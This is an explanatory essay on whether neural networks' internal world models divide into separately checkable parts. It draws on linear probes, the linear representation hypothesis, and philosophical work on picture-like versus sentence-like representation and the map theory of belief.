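# Do the world models inside neural networks divide into separately checkable parts?

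## What is a world model, and what would a separately checkable part of one be?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Language networks learn to predict the next word of a text, and vision networks learn to label, describe or complete images. While learning, some of them appear to build an internal record of the things their inputs are about. In 2023, for example, researchers studied Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and recovered the position of the pieces from its internal numbers.

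Researchers call such a record a world model, but what kind of thing it is remains an open question. If it resembles a list of sentences ("there is a black piece on e4", and so on for every square), a person could find each claim and check it separately. If it resembles a map or a picture, it may contain a lot of information without having a natural smallest piece that is true or false.

### Activations, directions and probes

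A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a function to the total and passes the result on, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but a layer's activation, the list of numbers its units produce for a particular input, changes with every input.

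Suppose a toy network receives weather reports and has a layer of only two units. The layer produces the activation (3, 1) for "the tar on the road is melting" and (−4, 2) for "there is frost on the windscreen". Each activation is a point on a plane, where we can also draw an arrow from the origin to (0.8, 0.6). An activation's position along the arrow is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, which gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 for the melting tar and −3.2 + 1.2 = −2 for the frost. If other hot reports also score above zero and other cold ones below, then the rule "above zero means hot" is a linear probe, and the arrow marks the direction that represents temperature in this layer.

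A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to recover a fact from a network's activations. They choose the fact, collect inputs for which they already know the answer, use a computer to find the multipliers, and test the result on fresh inputs. Real layers have far more than two units, so an activation has a position along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a cat, which scores high on furriness, pointy-earedness and many other features.

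A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates the two claims. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers make an intervention, which means changing activations or weights and checking whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. In the toy network, moving the melting-tar activation five steps backwards along the arrow takes it from (3, 1) to (−1, −2), which scores −2, as cold as the frost. If the network's advice switches from sunscreen to gloves, the later layers depend on that direction. If the advice stays the same, the probe probably found a by-product.

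The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent properties of their inputs, called features, as directions in the space of their activations. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, and the weak version covers only some.

Neither the strong nor the weak version works well as a general law. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week, which two older language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent as points on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a feature that fails the test was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one place inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. That seems right, and it means that success with one feature is little evidence about the next.

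### What counts as a world model

From here on, this report uses the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), which illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into images, the first part of the network turns the images into activations, and the rest turns the activations into motor commands. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them gives the robot's position on a floor plan, and that position matches the one a person would find by looking in the room.

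In symbols, let *w* be a state of the world, α the camera, *f*₁ the first part of the network, *g* the simple function that recovers the floor plan, and φ the function that takes the real room straight to the floor plan. The network has a world model when

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

so that both routes from room to floor plan end at the same point. In practice the two sides agree only approximately, and Li and colleagues take a loose fit as a sign that the model explains just part of what the network does. Behind the agreement lies shared structure: relations among the activations mirror relations among the states of the room.

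*g* has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated function could compute the floor plan from almost anything, even raw camera images, and its success would then be due to its own computation rather than to the network. So *g* is normally linear, like the hot-or-cold probe, and φ has to be something that a person can understand. Li and colleagues also check whether an equally simple function can recover the floor plan from the network's input or output. If it can do so from the input, the network did not have to learn the floor plan. If it can do so from the output, the task more or less required the network to represent it.

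Good behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could play perfect noughts and crosses by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game.

The definition also requires a network only to represent the present state, not to simulate what would happen if the robot turned left. Many researchers require more. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) note in *Beyond World Models* that the term has no agreed definition, and they follow what they take to be the prevailing usage, in which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The weaker definition is enough for a question about parts, because a network that simulated the future would still need some representation of the present to start from, and one could still ask whether that representation divides into parts.

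A world model can be very small. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that unit at zero the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one it wrote positive text. Later work questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction, with results that Li and colleagues call unclear. A single number has no parts to check separately, but a model of a floor plan or a game board might, and for those it helps to be careful about what "true" means.

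### Truth, accuracy and error

A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person can believe, doubt or deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that propositions are the primary bearers of truth and falsity, and that different people can hold such attitudes toward the same proposition. A proposition's truth condition is the circumstance in which it is true. For example, the proposition *it is hot outside* is true if it is hot outside.

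Pictures fit this less well. Gregory (2020), in *Pictures, propositions, and predicates*, discusses a photograph, from about the 1890s, of a railway line near Duncannon. It has accuracy conditions, one of which is the presence of a train, but people would more readily call it accurate than true. Something can be accurate without being a proposition. The predicate "is red" is accurate of a tomato and inaccurate of a lime, but nobody can believe it until somebody supplies a subject. Gregory thinks pictures are like predicates, in that a photograph fixes how things look from a viewpoint and its user supplies which viewpoint. Crane, in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, also denies that whatever is accurate must have propositional content. A test for checkable parts should accept accuracy as well as truth, or it will rule out pictures by definition.

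Accuracy also comes in degrees. Siegel's *The Contents of Visual Experience* explains this by counting how many of an experience's contents are accurate. Suppose you seem to see a red cube in front of you and a blue ball to the left, but the ball is really black. Your experience is right about where the ball is and wrong about its colour, so it is partly accurate. This explanation works only if the experience already divides into separable contents, and it is in doubt whether a network's world model does. Accuracy can also vary without such a division. A thermometer that is off by one degree is more accurate than one that is off by ten, though each gives only a single reading.

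Checking makes sense only for something that could be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog whose brain state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. To count its response to a bee as an error, we have to say what the state has the function of tracking, and for a network that function would come from training.

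They also describe how one might detect a mistake in a language model. The model might produce a plural verb for a singular subject. If a probe finds "plural" in the activation, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is decent evidence that the internal state was wrong about the sentence. This evidence still depends on a prior account of the state's function, because a probe alone cannot distinguish a mistaken state from one that was about something else all along.

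### Three conditions on a separately checkable unit

A separately checkable unit is a part of a world model that meets three conditions:

1. It is assessable: it is true or false, or more or less accurate, by itself.
2. It is independent: it can vary while the other parts stay fixed.
3. It is privileged: it belongs to a division that the representation really has, as opposed to one that an observer could have drawn anywhere.

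This threefold test is the reference's own working definition. None of the authors above proposes it, though each condition has relatives in their work.

To illustrate independence, we can add two features to the toy network, wind and daylight. Wind lies along the direction (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to temperature. The melting-tar report scores −1 for wind both before and after the intervention, so we can change the temperature without changing the wind. Daylight lies along the first number, which is positive for day and negative for night. The same intervention moves that number from 3 to −1, so the report of a hot day becomes one of a cold night. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats right angles between features as a stronger property than having a direction for each, and says the angles are rarely perfect in practice. One reason is superposition,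 the packing of many features into overlapping directions.

Privilege is harder to pin down. The activation (3, 1) is 3 on the first unit and 1 on the second. It is equally 3 of temperature and −1 of wind, and one could turn the axes by any other angle and get another description that is just as correct. The formula that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers for the linear representation hypothesis makes the gap easy to see. It treats a network's internal state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept:

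*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

But different terms can give the same sum, as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both give 7. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that the hypothesis does not imply a clean decomposition into unique directions at right angles. We need something besides the sum to pick out one division as the real one, which philosophers call a canonical decomposition. Researchers have tried to find it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

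There is some evidence that some ways of dividing a world model fit the network better than others. When Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT in 2023 to tell black pieces from white, the probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. The same kind of probe reached 99 per cent when it had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, according to Lee and colleagues. So the second description fits the network's numbers better, though both would have seemed equally natural to a person. This is still some way from showing that each square is a separate unit.

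A part can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. If you cut a photograph of a street in half, the left half is assessable, because it is accurate or inaccurate about the left side of the street. It is also independent, because someone could retouch it without changing the right half. But it is perhaps not privileged, because a cut one centimetre further over, or a diagonal one, would have produced pieces that were just as good.

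The word "red" in "the ball is red", by contrast, is a real constituent of the sentence, and a writer can swap it for "blue", but alone it is neither true nor false. The same goes for concepts inside a network. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active does not establish whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

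Independence can fail even when the other conditions seem to be met. A thermometer conveys both "it is above 10 degrees" and "it is above 20 degrees", and each claim can be assessed, but no column height could indicate a temperature above 20 degrees and not above 10. The same problem is widespread in maps, because moving one town changes its distance from all the others.

This matters to anyone who has to audit a network, which means finding out what it represents as true and whether it is right. Chalmers describes the ideal tool as a thought log, a running record of a system's goals and judgements. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning and a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. He concedes that the full log may be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. This seems manageable, because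 a finite set of basic entries could generate the full log, and the auditor would check that set.

A world model without basic entries is a worse problem for an auditor. Chalmers allows for map-like states that are true or false without having the structure of a sentence, and suggests specifying their content as a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure. An auditor could log such a structure, but perhaps only as a single entry that covers hundreds of places without listing them separately. Probes would not solve this either, because each one tests only for something the auditor already thought to look for.

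## What makes a representation picture-like rather than sentence-like?

Someone can learn where a cat is from a photograph of it on a mat or from the sentence "the cat is on the mat." The philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished these two kinds of representation by their parts, calling picture-like ones iconic and sentence-like ones discursive. Iconic representations follow what he called the picture principle, which says that the parts of a picture are themselves pictures of parts of what the whole picture shows.

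*Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (Balog, 2009) illustrates the principle with Leonardo's *Last Supper*. A piece of the painting might show part of an apostle or part of the table. By contrast, most runs of letters in the sentence "There were twelve apostles" represent nothing, and a run that happens to spell a word, such as "post", does not represent anything at the supper.

### Four test cases

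A photograph easily passes this test. To use Maley's example from *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, if you cut the ears out of a photograph of a cat, you have a photograph of the cat's ears.

Some parts of the sentence "the cat is on the mat" stand for parts of the scene it describes, as "the cat" stands for the cat. Other parts, such as "at is on th", stand for nothing. Only the words and phrases that make up the sentence count. Fodor calls these its constituents, and he calls the division of a sentence into them its canonical decomposition. He thinks a picture has parts but no constituents, and so no canonical decomposition, because it can be cut anywhere and every piece will still stand for part of what it shows.

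A thermometer fails the test that parts of a representation stand for parts of what it represents. If a column of mercury 70 mm high represents 70 °C, the bottom 10 mm does not represent part of the temperature, because temperatures have no parts. Maley explains this by distinguishing extensive magnitudes, such as length and mass, from intensive ones, such as temperature and density. Joining two lengths gives their sum, but pouring together two cups of water at 40 °C does not give water at 80 °C. Someone could record the days since their last birthday with a piece of string, adding an inch a day, and each inch would stand for a day. If they instead warmed a mug of water by one degree a day, the temperature would have no parts to stand for the individual days.

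Whether a bar chart obeys the principle depends on what the chart represents. Suppose it shows the number of cats in three towns. Each bar is about one town, so cutting between the bars gives parts that each represent part of the chart's subject. Cutting a bar horizontally also works, on Maley's reasoning, because half of a bar that represents 40 cats can represent 20 of them. But if the same bars show each town's average temperature, half a bar represents nothing. Maley concludes that the principle is less interesting than it seemed, which looks right if the aim is to sort representations into kinds.

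Fodor also distinguished pictures from sentences by how they divide the world into things. A photograph of three giraffes also shows a family of giraffes and, in his example, an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. The phrase "three giraffes" gives only one of these descriptions, and using it requires the concepts of three and giraffe, whereas a camera can take the photograph without any concepts. If a network's state were iconic in this sense, a probe might recover the number of giraffes from it even though nothing in the state stood for the number three.

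Balog doubts Fodor's claim that, in both kinds of representation, the content of the whole depends on the content of the parts. One patch of paint shows Judas's eyes only because of where it is in the painting, and the same patch in another painting might show the markings on a snake. This is a problem for checking a picture piece by piece, because a piece's content may depend on the pieces around it.

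Fodor also proposed a way to detect iconic representations by timing mental processes. If you have a written list of people and their hair colours, finding out whether anyone has red hair takes longer as the list grows, which psychologists call an item effect. With a group photograph, you could use a filter that passes only reddish light, which works as quickly for 25 people as for five. So the absence of an item effect is some evidence that a mental process uses icons. The test does not transfer well to neural networks, because a typical image network runs through the same layers whether the image shows five people or 25, so its speed is not evidence of its format.

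### One rule or a list of rules

Thermometers seem to have more in common with pictures than with sentences, even though they fail the picture principle. To explain this, Greenberg (2021) argues in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* that whether a sign is picture-like depends on the kind of rule that connects it to its content.

Greenberg compares two systems that use the same dial to show how much water is in a tank. The dial has five positions, from 0° to 180°, and the tank holds up to four gallons. In System I a single formula covers every position:

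gallons = angle ÷ 45

In System S there is no formula, only a list:

- 90° means 0 gallons
- 180° means 1 gallon
- 45° means 2 gallons
- 135° means 3 gallons
- 0° means 4 gallons

A dial at 90° means two gallons in System I and an empty tank in System S. You can't tell from the dial which system is in use. Greenberg calls System I iconic because the content depends on the form of the sign through a natural relation, here multiplication. System S is symbolic because it merely pairs signs with contents, as a dictionary does. Someone who understands 0° and 45° in System I can therefore work out 90°, while a user of System S has to look it up.

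A representation can use both kinds of rule. In a seating chart, the names are symbolic because each stands for a person by convention, but the layout is iconic because the positions of the names mirror the positions of the seats. A network's model of a game board could likewise combine arbitrary codes for the pieces with an orderly arrangement of the squares, which would make it sentence-like in one respect and picture-like in another. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2023) also distinguishes the two by their rules of interpretation, and treats the difference as a matter of degree.

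Greenberg's essay is about signs that people use to communicate, although it suggests that the categories also apply to minds. Researchers can ask people what rule they follow when they use a sign. Nobody wrote down a rule for a network's activations, so researchers have to infer it from what the activations have in common with the world.

### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Philosophers usually say that a picture-like representation shares structure with what it represents. In an analogue representation, some magnitude rises or falls with the thing it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. A digital display doesn't work this way, because the digits "34" are not bigger than the digits "33". In a structural representation, relations among the parts correspond to relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map correspond to distances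 on the ground.

To make "mirror" precise, let *X* be the things represented, with a relation *R* among them, and let *Y* be the states that represent them, with a relation *R*′. A function *f* from *X* to *Y* is a homomorphism if, for every *x*₁ and *x*₂ in *X*,

if *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂), then *R*′(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

An isomorphism is stricter. It pairs each member of *X* with exactly one member of *Y*, with none left over on either side, and the condition holds in both directions:

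*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) if and only if *R*′(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that isomorphism is too strict. A thermometer whose column moves in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100 cm has 101 possible heights, but there are far more than 101 temperatures, so the two can't be paired one-to-one. A homomorphism allows several temperatures to share a height. If *R* and *R*′ both mean "is no greater than", then 20.2 °C and 20.7 °C can both map to 20 cm and the relation is still preserved. The thermometer therefore still represents temperature, but with limited resolution.

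Homomorphisms are also easy to construct, however. Maley imagines representing 0 °C, 1 °C and 2 °C by heights of 12 cm, 44 cm and 5 cm. This assignment preserves order if we invent a relation on which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm. To exclude such cases, Maley requires the relation to be the natural ordering of the magnitudes, so that greater heights go with greater temperatures.

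### Does structure represent if nothing uses it?

Maley and Fintan Mallory disagreed in 2026 about what follows from this. Maley argues that structural and analogue representation are the same thing. On this view, the usual examples look different only because thermometers vary along one dimension and maps or photographs along several. In a greyscale photograph, lighter points stand for lighter points of the scene, points further left for points further left, and higher points for higher ones, so the photograph does along three dimensions what a thermometer does along one. Even a "you are here" diagram in a shopping centre fits, because the positions of its markers preserve the positions of the shops.

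Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, accepts homomorphism rather than requiring isomorphism, because isomorphism would forbid a system from having two states with the same content, and there seems to be no reason to forbid that. But Mallory does not treat analogue structure and structural representation as the same thing. Mallory insists that a relation between two states represents something only if the system has an operation that exploits that relation. Without such an operation, the system has analogue structure but not structural representation.

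Mallory argues that adding dimensions does not make a representation more picture-like, because a medium can vary in more ways than the system responds to. For example, a machine might read thermometers by matching each height against a list of warnings. The heights are still in order, and that order might reduce the damage from small errors if similar heights have similar warnings. But the machine never compares one height with another, so on Mallory's view the difference between two heights does not represent a difference in temperature.

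The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* contrasts a weaker definition, which requires only a corresponding relation, with a stricter one from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which requires the relation itself to carry content. Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation and describes only what type of representation it is.

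For neural networks, though, that question is hard to set aside. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural correspondence between a language model and the world is not enough for representation unless it plays an appropriate role. Mallory's condition also helps with the problem that homomorphisms are too easy to find. There are many ways to measure how close two activations are, and none is obviously the natural one. If later layers compute a particular relation, that is a good reason to study it instead of one an observer made up.

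By contrast, a network could have a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, with a clear map in its activations, even if the rest of the network didn't use the map's distances.

### Formats without pictures or sentences

People make photographs, charts and seating plans for other people to read, so these may be a poor guide to representations inside a network. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn that many difficulties arise when philosophers apply assumptions about public representations to brains and AI systems.

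Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, explain how public pictures differ from internal representations. A public picture is meant to communicate, and it gets its content partly from intentions and conventions. An internal state gets its content from its function and its natural relations to the world, and the parts of the system that receive it respond mechanically, without an inner viewer.

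Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani give an example from vision research. People can follow a moving object while its colour or shape changes. Vision may keep track of the object as long as some of the properties it relies on carry over from one moment to the next. If the colour changes, for example, a smooth path is enough. Some theorists instead proposed an inner pointer that works like the word "this" and stays attached to the object. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani suspect that the analogy with language made the simpler explanation harder to see.

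*The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) instead defines formats by computation. On this account, the format of an internal state consists of the constraints on which transformations the system can apply to it.

Female baboons keep track of rank both between families and within them. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggests that their representation of rank works like a family tree, in which moving one animal changes its relations to all the others in one step. Suppose there are 40 animals and the lowest rises to the top. A list of sentences ("A ranks above B", "A ranks above C", and so on) would need 39 corrections, but a tree would need only one move. The computational account requires only that one operation change many relations together, not that anything in the baboon's brain look like a tree.

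This account is useful for questions about separate checking because it defines independence by what the system can do. A drawback is that it allows for formats with no counterpart among public representations, so a researcher who asks whether a network holds a map or a list may find that it holds neither.

### Several formats in one transformer

Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate activation for each token. Mallory argues that transformers have several kinds of vehicle (things that carry content) and several formats.

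Some of the network's representations are only labels. Token 501 need not be related to token 502, so the numbering is like System S. Other content lies in directions in activation space, often spread over many units, and may have analogue structure. Mallory also finds content in the distances between activations, and distinguishes what the weights store from what the activations carry for a particular input.

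The distances matter because of attention. An attention head is a component that compares the activations of different tokens, and the results determine how much information passes from one token to another. It multiplies one activation by a learned matrix to get a query *q*, multiplies another by a second matrix to get a key *k*, and computes their dot product:

*q* · *k* = *q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + … + *qₙkₙ*

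Suppose a head has the query (3, 1) and the keys (1, 3) and (−3, −1). The dot products are 6 and −10, so the head gives more weight to the first key, which is also the closer of the two. These three vectors have equal length, and for such vectors a higher dot product always means a shorter distance. When lengths differ, the key with the higher dot product can be the more distant one, because a dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths.

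The learned matrices can also discard some dimensions before the comparison. One head might compare temperature and ignore wind, while another does the opposite. So even if the activations have thousands of dimensions, a given head may use only some of them. This is Mallory's distinction between a medium and a format.

Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in order and compresses what it has read into one activation. Mallory argues that recurrent networks have no operation that compares the activations of separate words, so the relations between those activations go unused. This may be slightly overstated, since some recurrent networks do multiply activations together, but attention makes such comparisons a routine part of a transformer's computation.

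Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers support at best a "linear" format for processing, whereas human language needs a richer one. ("Linear" here describes the processing, not the linear probes that researchers train.) According to Sprevak and Fallon, Klein accepts that language models can represent complex structures and denies only that their own formats are complex. This is compatible with Mallory's view, because a network could have several formats that are all simple.

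### Tests for a network

Researchers can test whether neighbouring states stand for neighbouring things by comparing the distances between many pairs of activations with the distances between the things they represent. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* describes an area of the visual cortex where neurons that lie side by side represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. The units of a language network have no such layout, so the comparison has to use distances between activations rather than between the units themselves.

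A linear probe can succeed whether or not a representation is picture-like. A network could represent Greenberg's water tank with five units, one for each level from 0 to 4 gallons, with the unit for the current level at 1 and the others at 0. Multiplying the units' values by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively and adding the results always gives the right number of gallons, so a linear probe scores perfectly. But any two of the five activation patterns are √2 apart, so "three gallons" is no closer to "four gallons" than to "empty". A network with a single unit that takes the values 0 to 4 would get the same probe score, but the distances between its activations would match the differences in water level.

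It is harder to test whether parts of a representation stand for parts of what it represents, because someone has to decide what the parts are. Balog raises this problem for brains, where an arbitrary slice of a neural event may be too small or too scattered to represent anything. The toy weather network has the same problem. If we delete its second unit, the temperature score falls from 3 to 2.4 for the melting tar and from −2 to −3.2 for the frost. The remaining half of the activation gives a rough reading of the whole temperature rather than an exact reading of any part.

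A vision network that keeps a separate activation for each patch of an image is a better candidate for a picture-like representation. Researchers can check whether the activation for one patch describes only that patch. They should also test arbitrary pieces of the representation, because a few well-chosen pieces of a sentence would pass the same test.

The remaining test is whether later computation uses the relations. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a similar demand of neuroscience, where evidence for a representation should depend partly on how later operations use it. Testing this in a network requires an intervention. Suppose a language model can say how far apart two towns are, and a probe places them at 2 and 5 along some direction. Moving the second town to 9 should increase the model's answer, since the distance grows from 3 to 7. Moving both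 towns up by 4 instead, to 6 and 9, should not change the answer, since they are still 3 apart. If the model passes both checks, it probably computes with the distance between the towns. If neither change has any effect, the model may have memorised the answer, or it may use a different direction from the one the probe found.

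## Do pictures and maps have natural smallest parts that can be true or false?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. David Armstrong, David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson later took up the comparison. On the map theory of belief, a person's beliefs about the world resemble one large map more than a long list of sentences. The main rival, the language of thought hypothesis that Fodor defended, holds that people think in sentence-like states built from reusable parts.

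The usual argument for a language of thought starts from two facts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and there is in principle no limit to how many new thoughts a person can have. Reusable parts would explain both facts. Defenders of the map theory answer that maps explain them equally well. Blumson's example in *Mental Maps* is that anyone who can read a map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy can also read one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood.

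Maps also store a lot of information in a small space. Someone who knows how many planets there are also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on. In *Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations* (2006), Schwitzgebel points out that a list would need a sentence for each of these beliefs, while a small map could cover them all. But this makes it hard to say where one belief stops and the next begins. In *Iconic Propositions* (2020), Fitts accepts this and treats the whole model as primary and a single proposition as a part or aspect of it, much as a Venn diagram of several sets also shows that two of them overlap.

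### The jigsaw argument

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argued in 1996 that you could make many different jigsaw puzzles out of one map, and that none would have a special claim to contain all and only the basic pieces. Their reason, in a passage that Blumson quotes, is that maps have "no natural minimum unit of truth-assessable representation". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A piece of a map is itself a map, which can be right or wrong about part of the territory.
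2. Any such piece has smaller pieces that can also be right or wrong. The part that stands for a city, for example, has parts that stand for parts of the city.
3. So there is no smallest piece that can be right or wrong.
4. So there are no basic pieces, and no way of cutting up the map is better than the others.

Fodor reached the same conclusion in 2008, when he used the picture principle to deny that icons have a canonical decomposition. Even Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, who think maps work very much like language, asked in 1999 whether a region of uniform colour consists of its left and right halves or its top and bottom halves.

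The argument involves three claims that are easy to run together:

- Parts of a map can be true or false, or more or less accurate.
- There is a smallest part of this kind.
- One way of dividing the map is privileged.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept that parts of maps can be true or false, but deny that there is a smallest such part or that any division is privileged. Step 4 infers that no division is privileged from the lack of a smallest part, and this inference is weak. You can cut any piece of an orange into smaller pieces of orange, yet the segments are still a more natural division than slices a centimetre thick. A map might also have a natural division even if it has no smallest part.

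Step 2 is also an idealisation, since a real map has only finite detail. Blumson doesn't think this helps much, because the smallest pieces that still represented anything would be far too numerous to explain how people understand the whole map.

For some diagrams, however, step 2 is false. *Depiction and Composition* (2014), a chapter of a later book by Blumson, gives the example of a chess diagram, whose content depends on two colours, six kinds of figurine and 64 squares. A diagram square showing a white knight is right or wrong about one square of the board, but half of that square is not a claim about half a knight. The notation defines the squares as units, and an editor can change one without changing the other 63. So a chess diagram seems to have separately checkable units, although some people would hesitate to call it a picture. The jigsaw argument therefore has to be limited to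 maps and pictures that vary more or less continuously.

### Four towns

Parts that can be true or false may still be unable to change one at a time. Suppose a map shows town A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3) and D at (0, 3), with distances in kilometres. The four towns form a rectangle, and there are six distances between them. If the cartographer moves C to (4, 6), three of the six change at once:

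| Distance | C at (4, 3) | C at (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 4 | 4 |
| BC | 3 | 6 |
| CD | 4 | 5 |
| DA | 3 | 3 |
| AC | 5 | 7.2 |
| BD | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the cartographer wants to change only AC. The other five distances fix two triangles, ABD and CBD, which share the side BD. The only possible change is to fold CBD over that side, which moves C to about (1.1, −0.8), 1.4 km from A. So AC can be 5 km or 1.4 km, but it can't be 6 km on a flat map if the other distances stay the same.

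A list of six sentences has no such restriction. You can change "A is 5 km from C" to "A is 6 km from C" and leave the other five sentences as they were, even though the list is then inconsistent, because no arrangement of towns on flat ground makes all six sentences true.

In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp treats partial updating as a basic difference between maps and sentences. People often update only part of a list, but they could not draw a map with only some of its relations updated.

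Schwitzgebel applies the difference to belief. Sam believes that a mountain peak is 10 km north of a river and 10 km south of the coast, and that an oasis is 5 km due east of the peak. Sam then learns that the peak is 15 km north of the river and 5 km south of the coast. If Sam's beliefs form a map, moving the peak automatically puts the oasis about 7 km south-east of it. If they form a list of sentences, Sam can correct the ones about the river and the coast and still believe that the oasis is due east of the peak.

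Human behaviour doesn't clearly favour either view. When Gary replaces Georgia as head of a department, colleagues realise without effort that Gary will now run the meetings and sign the forms, which suggests a map. But one of them may still go to the head's office to look for Georgia, and a list explains this mistake more easily. A defender of maps could say that the colleague has several conflicting maps, though Schwitzgebel notes that this raises new questions about how the maps are related.

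In the example of the towns, the positions can vary independently even though the distances can't. "C is at (4, 3)" could change to "C is at (4, 6)" while the claims about A, B and D stayed the same, and a person could check the four positions one by one. Four positions take eight numbers, but sliding the whole group north or east, or turning it, doesn't change its shape. Subtracting one number for each of these three movements leaves five for the shape, so the six distances can't all vary freely.

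Whether the map has independent parts depends on which facts we count as its parts. We can count positions only if the map has a grid. Camp imagines drawing a plan of an estate to build after winning the lottery, with a pond, gardens and a house, before choosing a site. The plan rules out some arrangements of the pond and the house, but it doesn't place either anywhere on Earth. If our map of the four towns were like this, "C is at (4, 3)" would give C's position on the paper, not in the territory. The map would represent only how the towns lie relative to one another, and those relations constrain each other.

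### Colours as predicates

Casati and Varzi answered their own puzzle with a theory of what the basic parts of a map are. In their theory, regions of a map work like names and colours work like predicates. All the regions of one colour together form what they call an atomic map stage. A world map in blue and green has two atomic stages, one containing all the blue and the other all the green. As *Depiction and Composition* sets out the theory, an atomic stage is true if and only if:

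- (a) the places that its coloured region stands for have the property that the colour represents, and
- (b) the places that the rest of the map stands for lack that property.

The whole map is true if and only if all its atomic stages are true. It therefore works like several sentences joined by "and".

This does give a privileged division. Neither the left half nor the top half of a blue ocean is an atomic stage, so we don't have to choose between them. But atomic stages are not the smallest parts that can be true or false. Suppose the four towns are red dots on white paper. Together the dots make up one atomic stage, so if the cartographer misplaces C, the whole stage is false, even though A, B and D are in the right places. Anyone checking the map would want to know which dot was wrong. Camp objects that atomic stages are too large to be the basic units, because we can assess smaller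 regions within them.

Camp describes Pratt's 1993 theory, which uses smaller units. Each unit is a symbol at a location, and it is true if the thing the symbol stands for is at the corresponding place. On this theory, three of our dots are true and one is false, which seems the better result.

Camp also rejects Pratt's theory, because it makes a map equivalent to a list of symbols with their coordinates. The reader would then have to infer the distance from the post office to the park, which a real map already contains. Camp adds that if the entries were separate propositions, someone could update the map only partially. This second objection doesn't seem decisive in the case of the towns. If you change C's entry from (4, 3) to (4, 6), you leave no outdated distance behind unless you had also written the distances down. That leaves the first objection, that the reader of a list has to compute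 relations that a map already contains.

Camp herself holds that maps are structured but not propositional. Their parts recur with the same meaning, as words do, but combine differently. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" contain the same words in different roles, and a sentence can contain other sentences to any depth. Putting two markers on a map gives neither a special role, and always means that certain things are in certain places. A map can't represent that somebody in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. For Camp, a map is true if things in some region are laid out as its markers are. This allows for parts that can be true or false, but counts against treating the map as a collection of independent claims.

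Blank areas cause a further problem for checking maps in pieces. If a map shows mountains in grey, most readers would conclude that there are no mountains in a gap between two grey patches. If someone cuts the gap out, readers can no longer conclude anything about it. The philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks that a correct theory therefore needs condition (b), and that colours are not predicates, since "Portugal is mountainous" doesn't imply that Spain is flat. Blumson replies that the map is true whether or not there are mountains in the gap, and that readers infer there are none because they expect a helpful cartographer to have marked any mountains.

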